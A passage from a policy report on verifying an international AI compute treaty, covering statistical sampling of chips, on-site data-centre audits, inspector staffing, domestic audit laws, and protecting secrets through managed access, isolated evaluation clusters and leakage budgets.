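The workload depends much more on the treaty's limit than on the uncertainty about the stock. At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a small department could do the chip inspections. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would take about 3,400 inspectors even without 8-bit training, twelve times as many as the IAEA had.

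If the limit stays the same, the workload grows with the stock, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. If the limit rises with the largest training runs, the workload need not grow, because the compute used to train notable models has grown even faster, about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Detecting a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take only about 3,600 checks a year. Sampling therefore works well for a treaty about the newest and largest models, but poorly for one that tries to hold everybody below a fixed or falling limit.

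The Agency also has to choose the probability of detection. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the number of checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the rule that a covert adversary will not cheat if the probability of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. That cost must exceed about 1.11 times the gain at 90 per cent and 1.01 times at 99 per cent, so the extra checks add little deterrence. But A is also affected by the runs that the Agency misses, and may think one in ten is too many.

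### When the formula fails

All these figures assume that B can neither predict nor influence which chips the inspectors choose. A and B could draw up the list from jointly generated random numbers, like those for the network gateway, so that neither side controls it. B could still interfere afterwards by claiming that some of the chosen chips are lost or broken. Among the 33,600 chips in a year's sample, inspectors should expect only two or three to have been used in a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so B could hide the whole run by withholding three chips. The Agency should therefore insist on seeing broken chips, and treat a missing one as a failed check until B explains it.

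The register also has to be complete, because a sample drawn from it cannot include smuggled or otherwise unlisted chips. Inspectors can check for completeness by picking machines in a data centre and looking up their serial numbers in the register. This finds unregistered chips only in buildings the Agency already knows about.

Forged records are more damaging than missing ones. If an accidental fault leaves half of the incriminating chips without a readable snapshot, the Agency can compensate by doubling its sample, but no sample of records will be large enough if B can falsify the record on every chip. *A system overview* points out that attackers can secretly test their methods on copies of the verification equipment and use only those that work reliably, so the Agency should expect forgery to succeed nearly always or not at all. Inspectors therefore also have to examine the chips for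 tampering.

If the records are reliable, computers can check far more records than people can check chips. The same draft expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. A million clean checks would put the share of forbidden work at no more than about three in a million, provided that each workload checked represents the same amount of computing. Across 200,000 chips, that is less than the work of one chip. Physical inspections would then mainly help keep the records trustworthy.

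The formula also assumes that every chip is equally likely to be checked. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Making 95 per cent of the Agency's 33,600 checks at these five companies would save a lot of travel, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on anyone else's chips would then have only a 33 per cent chance of detection, and B would presumably put it there. If the Agency wants extra checks at suspicious sites, it should add them to an even sample of all chips rather than reduce that sample.

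Sampling in proportion to computing power may be awkward to negotiate. Based on Epoch AI's figures for chips sold since 2022, the United States would get 72 per cent of the 33,600 checks, or about 24,200, and China about 10 per cent, or 3,400. If the two countries insisted on splitting their combined total equally, the chance of detecting the run would be over 99.9 per cent in China but only 73 per cent in the United States. Proportional sampling also deals with a problem that Shavit raises, in which several owners each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run. He suggests treating all owners as a single prover for this purpose.

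The 90 per cent chance of detection applies to the whole run, so the Agency may learn of the breach only when the model is almost finished. In a year-long run, each monthly round has about a 17 per cent chance of finding the evidence, and the cumulative chance reaches 68 per cent after six months. To reach 90 per cent within the first three months, the Agency would need four times as many checks, or about 134,000 a year.

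A large site could finish much sooner. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size performs 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, so a run could go from the limit to twice the limit between two monthly rounds. The next round would almost certainly detect the run, because so many of the site's chips would hold snapshots, but B could already have copied the weights. If the Agency divided the same 33,600 checks into weekly rounds, a round one week after the run passed the limit would have a 77 per cent chance of detecting it, about a week before it reached twice the limit.

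## Carrying out an on-site audit

Sampling works only if the chips on the list exist and their records are genuine, and the Agency cannot fully verify this remotely. In the Supermicro smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who receives them, test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering.

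Attached monitors need similar checks, because a tap cannot record traffic that bypasses it. The whole design in MIRI's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, therefore depends on guards and inspections. Inspectors would check that the devices are installed and wired correctly, but would not have to examine the inside of every chip.

Visits need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in, and that more access can often make up for missing technology. But visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors can observe the state of a site only while they are there.

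### Routine visits, permanent presence and challenge inspections

The IAEA relies heavily on routine visits. Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), describes how states declare their nuclear material and its locations. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep them under surveillance. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, which averages a little over two per facility.

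A data centre could file an inventory similar to the IAEA's, which itemises all the nuclear material at a facility. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a confidential report of all the hardware on a site, including chips, servers, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Inspectors can count chips but have to measure nuclear powders and solutions, so chips are easier to account for in this respect. The paper rates the idea as hard to introduce now, since no international body has the power to demand such a report.

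The IAEA's routine visits to declared sites in Iraq failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the agency's reliance on mechanical inspections of individual facilities. The IAEA later began to assess each state as a whole, using many kinds of information. Since 1997 it has also offered states an Additional Protocol, under which they report more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to places outside their declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need a similar right of access to look for undeclared data centres.

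States may also disagree about the number of visits. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides disagreed on other points as well, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal. The later New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues consider that treaty a useful model for data centres because its inspectors had a short list of things to count and confirm.

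Stationing inspectors at a site permanently avoids the gaps between visits. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every departing truck to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors on both sides could do much of this work at the gate because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could detect the removal of chips, but they would need taps and records to learn what the chips had computed.

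The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires continuous on-site verification at declared data centres, probably through a combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and features in the chips. They point out that permanent supervision of private companies has a precedent, since American slaughterhouses cannot legally operate without government inspectors present. But placing a team of 30, the size of Votkinsk's, at each of the world's 60 or so largest AI sites would take about 1,800 inspectors, more than six times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. The Agency might reserve permanent teams for a few sites that could complete a forbidden training run between two visits.

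A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit prompted by a specific suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Yet no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator.

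*Article X*, part of a draft AI treaty published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would make challenge inspections harder to start by requiring a majority of the Executive Council to approve each one. The host would then have 24 hours to give access. If the council had only two members, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes for the first stage, both would have to approve, so each could block an inspection of its own sites.

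### Evidence from 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied these choices using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. It contains 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and an institution carried out the inspections in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more than two members, institutions carried them out in 47.4 per cent of cases.

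One explanation is that mutual inspection requires a lot of coordination, since a treaty with 100 members would involve 4,950 pairs of states. Other members may also find it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as politically motivated. The tenfold difference between the two percentages is less precise than it looks, because with only 99 mechanisms the 4.9 per cent can represent only two or three cases. The figures also describe what negotiators agreed to, which is weak evidence of what worked.

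Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA has permanent cameras and seals, and the organisation for the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBTO) has a monitoring network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should have a new inspectorate of its own, with three layers:

1. **Monitoring.** A global network collects data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements that companies provide voluntarily.
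2. **Visits.** Inspectors go to the largest sites routinely, and to others after an anomaly or a request from a member.
3. **Automatic challenges.** A sufficiently suspicious reading triggers an inspection, so no state has to accuse another.

Automatic challenges would address the main reason states have not used the chemical weapons procedure. But the trigger would have to be very reliable. A classifier that misjudges 50 of every 1,000 jobs, like the best one tested so far, would trigger inspections of compliant sites every day. A better trigger might be a mismatch between two independent measurements, such as a site's power use and its declared number of chips. Visits should also do more than back up remote monitoring, because the Agency can't rely on its instruments unless somebody has checked them.

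In the same database, all ten clauses against interfering with other states' satellites and similar means of observation, and all seven bans on concealment, are in two-party treaties. An AI treaty with many members would set a precedent by including such provisions.

### Preparing a visit to a 100,000-chip site

Nobody has carried out an international audit of an AI data centre. One might draw on arms-control practice and the steps that Avellar and Grunewald set out for export inspections. Suppose B has a site with 100,000 H100s, eight to a server and four servers to a rack. That makes 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks.

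The Agency gives B 24 hours' notice. It sends 15 people: eight who check hardware in pairs, two network engineers, two specialists in seals and tampering, an interviewer, an interpreter and a team leader. B supplies a map of the racks, an inventory with serial numbers, delivery records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors check the escorts' documents against the list. Anyone not on it, such as an unannounced lawyer or technician, does not join the tour until the Agency has confirmed their identity.

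B could hardly replace thousands of missing servers in 24 hours without the cameras recording it, but it could reconnect a cable or edit a file. The Agency should therefore already have the inventory, or at least a hash of it that B updates every week, so that B has to explain any change it makes after receiving notice.

When the notice arrives, B also hashes the site's other records (door logs, maintenance reports, camera recordings, network settings and power readings) and sends the hashes to the Agency. Inspectors later copy the records onto drives, seal them and leave them in a room that neither side can open alone. An hour missing from a door log may be a software fault. If the same hour is missing from the camera recordings, and somebody opened a tap's cabinet that day, the inspectors investigate that gap first.

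### Counting the hardware

The team first walks through the whole building and compares it with the map. If each pair of inspectors takes a minute per rack, four pairs can count 3,125 racks in about 13 hours, or two working days. The team also checks storerooms and plant rooms, since an unlisted room with heavy power cables and cooling pipes may contain computers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's power consumption with its declared number of chips. B's site should need about 140 megawatts at full load. If the meters show 180, the extra 40 megawatts would be enough to power about 29,000 more H100s. A reading well below 140 could mean that some racks contain replicas or broken machines.

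Next, inspectors check serial numbers in a random sample of servers. They should sample servers rather than individual chips, because a prover that removes chips will probably remove whole servers. To rule out with 95 per cent confidence that 1 per cent of the servers are missing or fake, they need to check 299 servers and find no problems. Reading all eight chips in 38 servers would give about 300 serial numbers, but would miss such a breach 68 per cent of the time. At 20 minutes per server, four pairs of inspectors need about 25 hours, or three working days.

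A matching serial number on a sticker isn't enough to confirm a server's identity, as the Supermicro case suggests. Avellar and Grunewald recommend screening with serial numbers, then confirming them with an attestation from a running chip, a slower check. The inspector connects a device directly to the server, requests the attestation and checks its signature against the public key in the register. If the serial number on the label is right but the key is wrong, that is serious evidence of a substitution.

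Some chips will be away for repair, and inspectors need to know how many to expect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, B would replace 450 chips a year. If each repair takes a month, about 38 chips should be away at any time. The study recorded only about five replacements a year, so the true rate at B's site could be several times higher, but even that would hardly explain 1,000 missing chips.

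### Examining seals, cameras and cables

The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, each with its own identifier. At B's site, the Agency could put seals on tap cabinets, cable ducts, power meters and the doors of racks that B rarely opens. Inspectors would compare each seal with a photograph from the day they attached it, and take a few away to examine under a microscope. A broken seal does not prove that B cheated, because technicians sometimes have to make urgent repairs. But B should have reported every opening, so an unreported break is a breach of procedure whatever the reason.

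Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that a second camera records anyone who covers or moves the first. A camera should also sign its pictures with a key stored in its hardware. To test for false video, an inspector can make an agreed gesture in front of a randomly chosen camera while a colleague at the Agency's headquarters watches the feed. If the gesture appears late or not at all, either the connection is faulty or somebody is replacing the pictures. The IAEA's specialised cameras are not sold commercially, so the Agency would have to order its own or adapt ordinary ones.

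The network engineers follow the cables out of a random sample of pods and compare them with the approved plan. They send a known message through each connection and check that its hash appears in the Agency's records. They can also use a reflectometer, an ordinary instrument for finding faults in optical fibre, to look for joints that aren't on the plan. The team should watch any unlisted cable until B has shown where both ends go, even though it may just be left over from an old installation.

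### Removing servers for laboratory tests

Some kinds of tampering leave no sign that inspectors can see on site. The Agency therefore picks ten servers at random and seals them in crates, and representatives of both sides travel with them to a laboratory in a third country. Specialists there look for added components and signs that a chip's casing has been opened, and compare the stored firmware with the approved version. They also take a few chips apart completely. The Agency should pay to replace any of B's chips that they destroy, which would cost about $2.4 million if they destroyed all 80, at $30,000 each.

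Laboratory tests are the least mature part of the audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed scale for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware. The scale's designers called that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The sample is also small. Finding no tampering in ten servers rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only tampering that affects more than about a quarter of the site's servers. The laboratory would have to build up evidence over many visits and give priority to servers with suspicious seals or logs.

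Between visits, the Agency could ask B to send in individual chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose such requests for enforcing export controls, allowing 24 to 48 hours to deliver a chip to a nearby embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already have routines for replacing chips, so a few hundred requests a year would be manageable for a site of this size. The method shows that a chip exists and has not left the region, but not which building it was in.

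### Interviewing staff and writing the record

Inspectors choose people to interview from the payroll and the door logs, so B can't present only its most reliable employees. They speak to each person in private and ask several people the same factual questions, such as which jobs ran in May, who has keys to the tap cabinets and why a pod lost its connection one night. The team uses any contradictions to decide which records to open next. If several people use identical phrases, somebody may have coached them.

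If one employee in ten knows about a secret job, and one in five of those would reveal it under questioning, 20 interviews would expose it about 33 per cent of the time and 100 interviews about 87 per cent, but nobody knows the real figures. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help but could also be abused. In a repressive state, honest employees may be just as frightened as guilty ones, so inspectors could infer little from their silence. Article X of the draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage, but it can't help someone who never reaches the border.

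Before leaving, the team writes a record of the visit. It follows Avellar and Grunewald's outline and lists the serial numbers inspected, every discrepancy, B's explanations and any proposed corrections. The inspectors attach photographs marked with the time and place, and both sides sign every page. The inspectors report only what they saw and measured and don't give a verdict, because the Agency still has to weigh their findings against its other evidence.

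B will not accept every request, and some refusals are reasonable. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a failure to cooperate as a violation in itself. B therefore needs to know in advance what it may refuse and what it must offer instead. The terms for this site might be:

| Step | B may refuse | B must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and team | An inspector it rejected when the Agency circulated its staff list | Entry for a substitute |
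| Records | Removal of copies from the site | Sealed copies in the jointly locked room |
| Counting racks | Entry to rooms without computers | A view from the door and the room's power readings |
| Serial numbers | Interruption of a running job | A seal on the server and a check within 24 hours |
| Seals, cameras and cables | Use of the inspectors' own cameras | Photographs by B's staff under the inspectors' direction |
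| Laboratory | Removal of drives with data | The server without its drives, which stay on site under seal |
| Interviews | Questions unrelated to the treaty | Private answers to all other questions |
| Record | Agreement with a finding | A signed objection, attached to the record |

Each alternative gives inspectors somewhat weaker evidence, so the Agency should also track how often B refuses. One postponed server is unremarkable, but if B postpones 40 of the 299 and all 40 are in the same hall, the inspectors should stay in that hall until they have checked them.

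### Recruiting and training inspectors

Most of this work takes skills that are common in the data-centre industry. Technicians can count racks and read serial numbers, and network engineers can trace cables. The Agency also needs a smaller number of people who have trained large models themselves, because only they can tell whether B's explanation of an odd record makes sense. Chip forensics has few experts outside manufacturers and intelligence services.

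Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying $500,000 each to the 34 inspectors who could do the chip checks at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $17 million a year, which is small compared with the roughly $3 billion cost of the chips at B's site alone. But governments would have to accept inspectors earning more than their own ministers.

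The chemical weapons organisation also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate might lose them even sooner, since companies would want to hire them. The inspectorate would also have to keep revising its procedures, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work.

Conflicts of interest arise when people move between the Agency and AI companies. An inspector who hopes to work for B's largest AI company may hesitate to write an unfavourable record, and one who joins a competitor could take B's methods with them. The Agency could require inspectors to sell their shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before joining one, although this would make recruitment even harder. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics in the United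 States have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement active in AI safety. Inspectors on an international team would face similar suspicion because of their nationalities. Pairing an inspector from a state friendly to A with one from a state friendly to B would at least let each side hear about the visit from someone it trusts.

Other inspectorates prepare with full rehearsals. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a practice inspection by the UN's disarmament research institute to confirm that a military storage site held no nuclear weapons. The team followed a model protocol based on earlier treaties and used satellite images and radiation measurements. A much larger test-ban exercise in Jordan lasted six weeks and involved over 200 people and about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to CTBTO's *On-Site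 Inspection Exercises*. The Agency could rehearse at a working data centre whose owner has hidden a few false servers and altered cables, and count how many the team misses. Such a trial could take place before there is a treaty.

### Access under domestic law

Domestic regulators are likely to gain access to AI companies before any international body does. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Another state would have little reason to rely on auditors the companies choose.

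The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A competing bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Neither bill is law. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would answer to the US government, and China would have no right to see their findings or send its own people.

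Some American states are also acting. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines this approach a year after the law passed. The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state's House has not agreed, and the provision will lapse unless the two chambers agree on a text by 5 January 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Both measures concern the risks of models, so neither would show what a data centre's chips had done.

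The European Commission can evaluate models through its AI Office, demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, and request corrections under Article 93. Martino Lena (2026) mentions in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. She objects that the AI Office still depends partly on the companies' own definitions of safety and compliance. For a treaty, the larger gap is that the Act covers only models on the European market, excludes military systems, and does not let the Commission send a team to count chips in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

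*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), another analysis of the Uppsala data, recommends starting with government oversight of AI companies while preparing international institutions for later. The Agency could then recruit trained domestic evaluators, and companies would get used to having outsiders on site.

American export inspections come closest to the audit of B's site, because officials visit foreign data centres to confirm that particular chips are there. Some foreign operators must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year in return for easier access to chips. But these inspections establish where the chips are, not what they compute. They also give a foreign buyer no right to inspect data centres in the United States, even though it may have to open its own to American officials.

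## Protecting secrets during verification

An official who visits a foreign data centre to count chips also sees the building, the guards and perhaps the names on the racks. A treaty audit would go much deeper, so B would have reason to worry about one even if it had broken no rule. Its secrets could leak in different ways:

| Secret | Value to a rival | How verification could expose it |
|---|---|---|
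| Weights | Whoever copies them has the model | Agency equipment that handles stored checkpoints |
| Algorithms | A rival can use them in its own models | Code that an inspector reads and remembers |
| Training data | Expensive to collect, sometimes private or classified | Documents that B opens to prove it followed a data rule |
| Customer data | Shows what companies and governments are working on | Traffic that B opens to answer a challenge |
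| Military uses | Shows which agencies rely on the site and when they are busy | Job lists, user names and the timing of work |
| Site layout and defences | Helps an attacker or saboteur | Maps, photographs and guards' routines |

An inspector might sell what she learns, or her government might question her when she comes home. That government might also have hidden something in the Agency's instruments. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could be used for sabotage as well as espionage. They suggest keeping such devices off the internet, partly so that nobody can send a command to many of them at once. Even if the Agency's staff are honest and nobody has tampered with its instruments, thieves could break into its offices and take what it has collected. An archive of several rival states' secrets would be an obvious target, including for states that never joined the treaty.

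### Why openness can invite attack

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this problem as a reason why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the first state needs to see more than its rival can safely show, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one. The problem is worst when the first state can't learn enough from outside and when its rival does permitted and forbidden work in the same building.

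Daley illustrates this with a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Data centres lie somewhere in between. They are big industrial sites, but a single cluster may train a commercial model one week and run work for an intelligence agency the next. An inspector checking only whether a training run stayed under the limit may also learn how quickly B could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

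Daley claims that in AI, improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Suppose country A gets better software for analysing country B's records. A can now detect smaller breaches, but it can also work out how often B's developers run experiments and how reliable B's hardware is. B can't know what future software will extract from the records A has stored, so it assumes the worst and hands over less. A is then less sure that B is complying. A's domestic critics call the treaty unverifiable, its government asks for more access, and B becomes more worried. No AI treaty exists to test this, and Daley argues mainly from nuclear history, but each step seems plausible.

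### What cryptography and isolation change

The usual response to concerns that verification would expose secrets, for example in Lawfare, is that computers can check secret information without revealing it. Methods include zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and isolated computers.

This reply seems largely right for weights, code and data. If A wants to be more certain about B's training run, the Agency can retrain 100 segments instead of ten and still give A only one verdict. The extra checking uses more of B's computing time but reveals hardly any more of its secrets, so it need not set off the spiral that Daley describes.

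The reply is much weaker for physical facts. The Agency has to know where B's chips are, how many there are and how much power they draw, and no cryptographic method can hide a building from the people who inspect it. An attacker would want the same information, which was Coe and Vaynman's concern. How much B loses depends on the site. Permits and satellite images already reveal the location and approximate power of many large commercial data centres, so an attacker would learn little more from an inspection. Inspecting a secret military site would reveal far more. Harack and colleagues' best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

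Verdicts that are harmless individually can also reveal secrets in combination. If the Agency issues one each time B finishes a run, A can work out B's schedule by counting them. Daley therefore asks for "filterability". B should be able to check what each instrument collected, what the Agency kept and what it passed on, and designers should measure how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. He also accepts that no such rule can limit what A's intelligence services infer from other sources. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology, but they too call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

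### Managed access and escorts

When people have to enter the building, the host can at least limit what they see. Managed access is inspection under agreed restrictions that shield unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, allows a host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors come in. At B's site, it could work like this:

1. Before the visit, B and the Agency agree which halls are sensitive and what the inspectors need to establish in each. In a military hall, that might be only the number of chips and the state of the taps and seals.
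2. B covers screens, whiteboards and any labels that name users or projects. Serial numbers and cables stay visible.
3. The inspectors choose racks at random, and B opens only those.
4. Escorts stay with the inspectors throughout, as they have for decades in nuclear arms control.
5. Before the inspectors leave, both sides go through the notes and photographs. Anything in dispute stays on the site under seal until they agree what to do with it.

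Inspectors remember what they see even when they are escorted, which is a good reason to let machines rather than people read B's code. Escorts also can't see what an instrument is recording. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design for each type of device, and that B scan every device and take a random sample apart. B should also physically limit how much data the devices can send. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya proposes a stricter limit for the sensors that listen for radio signals and sound from the servers, which would send the Agency only an alarm. He adds that B could require inspection teams to be made up of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

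### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem, because the radiation that can show a warhead is genuine can also reveal details of its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation, checks the measurement against agreed criteria and shows the inspectors only the result. Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and gives a yes-or-no result. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

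The device is useful only if the inspectors are sure it won't approve an empty box and the host is sure it doesn't store the spectrum. Cankaya reports that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both rivals can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

A simple circuit may be enough to test a warhead, but checking a training run requires the Agency's computers to repeat long calculations, read documents and accept new software whenever the rules change. No processor that can do all this is simple enough for both sides to inspect completely.

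### A secure evaluation environment

Cankaya's solution is to do without a shared computer. He proposes at least three small clusters inside B's data centre, each cut off from all outside networks. B trusts one of them, the Agency another and a third party the third, and they have different suppliers, hardware and software. The whole installation might be as small as three server racks. A check would have six steps:

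1. The Agency sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the other end has a receiver but no laser. B monitors the link through splitters and would notice any signal going the wrong way.
2. B supplies the records that match the hashes, and splitters deliver the same data to every cluster.
3. Each cluster recomputes the hashes, repeats the declared calculation and applies the treaty's rules.
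4. The clusters compare their results. If these differ, no result leaves the room.
5. An agreed result passes through a device of B's that turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light. It sends the result on in a batch or after a random delay, so neither the form of the pulses nor their timing can carry a hidden message. A splitter returns a copy to the Agency's cluster, which checks that B has not altered it.
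6. Both sides receive the same result. If all is well, this can be just the list of hashes that the clusters checked. If not, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

The Agency's cluster may need fast AI chips that the Agency doesn't trust, for instance because B's own supplier made them. Cankaya proposes controlling these chips with a small, secure computer, which would send them the inputs to a calculation but not the answer that B has claimed. A doctored chip couldn't copy B's answer, so it could pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

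Even when B produces a matching record, a check can fail to show whether B followed the rules. If the repeated calculation gives a different result from the one B recorded, the cause may be a false description of the work or a technical fault. If the clusters produce different results from one another, any of them could be faulty, and the parties have to investigate the machines before they can draw conclusions about B.

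*If you can't trust then verify* describes a very similar arrangement, called the "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' machines exchange only light through glass fibres. According to the paper, the remaining work is mostly putting existing technology together, though development is still at an early stage. Some of the parts have precedents. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long relied on several computers whose results must agree, though to guard against faults rather than spies. Researchers on the TrustGuard project built a prototype of a small circuit that checks an untrusted processor's work before letting any result out. Cankaya says that technical demonstrations across the field are still in their infancy and lack people and money.

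RAND's version, the trusted cluster, needs only one set of computers. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the Agency provides, guards and operates them, so it can rely on the results. B controls everything around them. It blocks cables and radio signals, supervises the operators and their screens, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and restricts how much data goes out. If B knows which tests the Agency will run, it can predict part of the output and look for anything that shouldn't be there. One set is cheaper than three, but B's secrets are on machines that only the Agency trusts, and B has no second result to compare. Someone could also bribe B's guards, though Baker and colleagues reply that B already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

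In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues instead propose running such checks in a whole data centre that both sides have verified, possibly in a neutral place. One centre would be easier to guard than hundreds of evaluation rooms, each of which adds a place where secrets could leak. However, B's data would have to travel there, presumably encrypted, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December give B more reason to fear that somebody will record the transfer and decrypt it years later. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave B's building, even in encrypted form.

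With any of these designs, someone or something still has to decide what to look for. Baker and colleagues compare three options. Fixed tests reveal the least, but somebody has to anticipate every case. Human auditors can follow up surprising results, but every intermediate result they see discloses more, so one proposal would physically isolate volunteer auditors. AI auditors can also follow up results, and the parties can wipe the AI's memory afterwards, but it is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough.

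### A leakage budget

The smaller the secret, the better the room has to be isolated. If a hidden channel carries *r* bits per second, a secret of *S* bits takes *t* = *S* / *r* seconds to leak. A trillion weights take up a terabyte, but a valuable algorithmic idea, such as a new formula for updating the weights together with the right settings, could fit into 300 bytes, or about two sentences of text.

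| Secret | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 254 years | 254,000 years |
| A customer's contract | 50 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| An algorithmic idea | 300 bytes | 0.002 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 40 minutes |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 4 minutes |

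Cankaya considers a kilobit-per-second limit realistic for a whole data centre. Such a limit protects the weights very well but does little to protect the ideas. It may be good enough for the server halls, where the purpose is to stop B from smuggling out a forbidden model. In the evaluation room, the purpose is to protect B from the Agency, whose programmable machines work directly on B's code and weights. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter there.

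B therefore needs a limit on how much information leaves the room, including the verdicts. A hostile government that had tampered with the Agency's cluster couldn't use it to send a message directly, but could make it disagree with the other clusters, which would stop a result from leaving. A missing result could stand for 1 and a normal one for 0. If the room gave a separate result for each of a million records a day, the government could extract up to a million bits (125 kilobytes) a day, enough for about 400 ideas.

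With a single verdict per day covering all the records, the maximum falls to 365 bits a year. B and the Agency could also agree that more than five failures in a year lead to an examination of the machines. The cluster could then choose only on which days, up to five, to cause a failure. There are about 5.3 × 10¹⁰ such choices, which amounts to 36 bits a year:

log₂(5.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36

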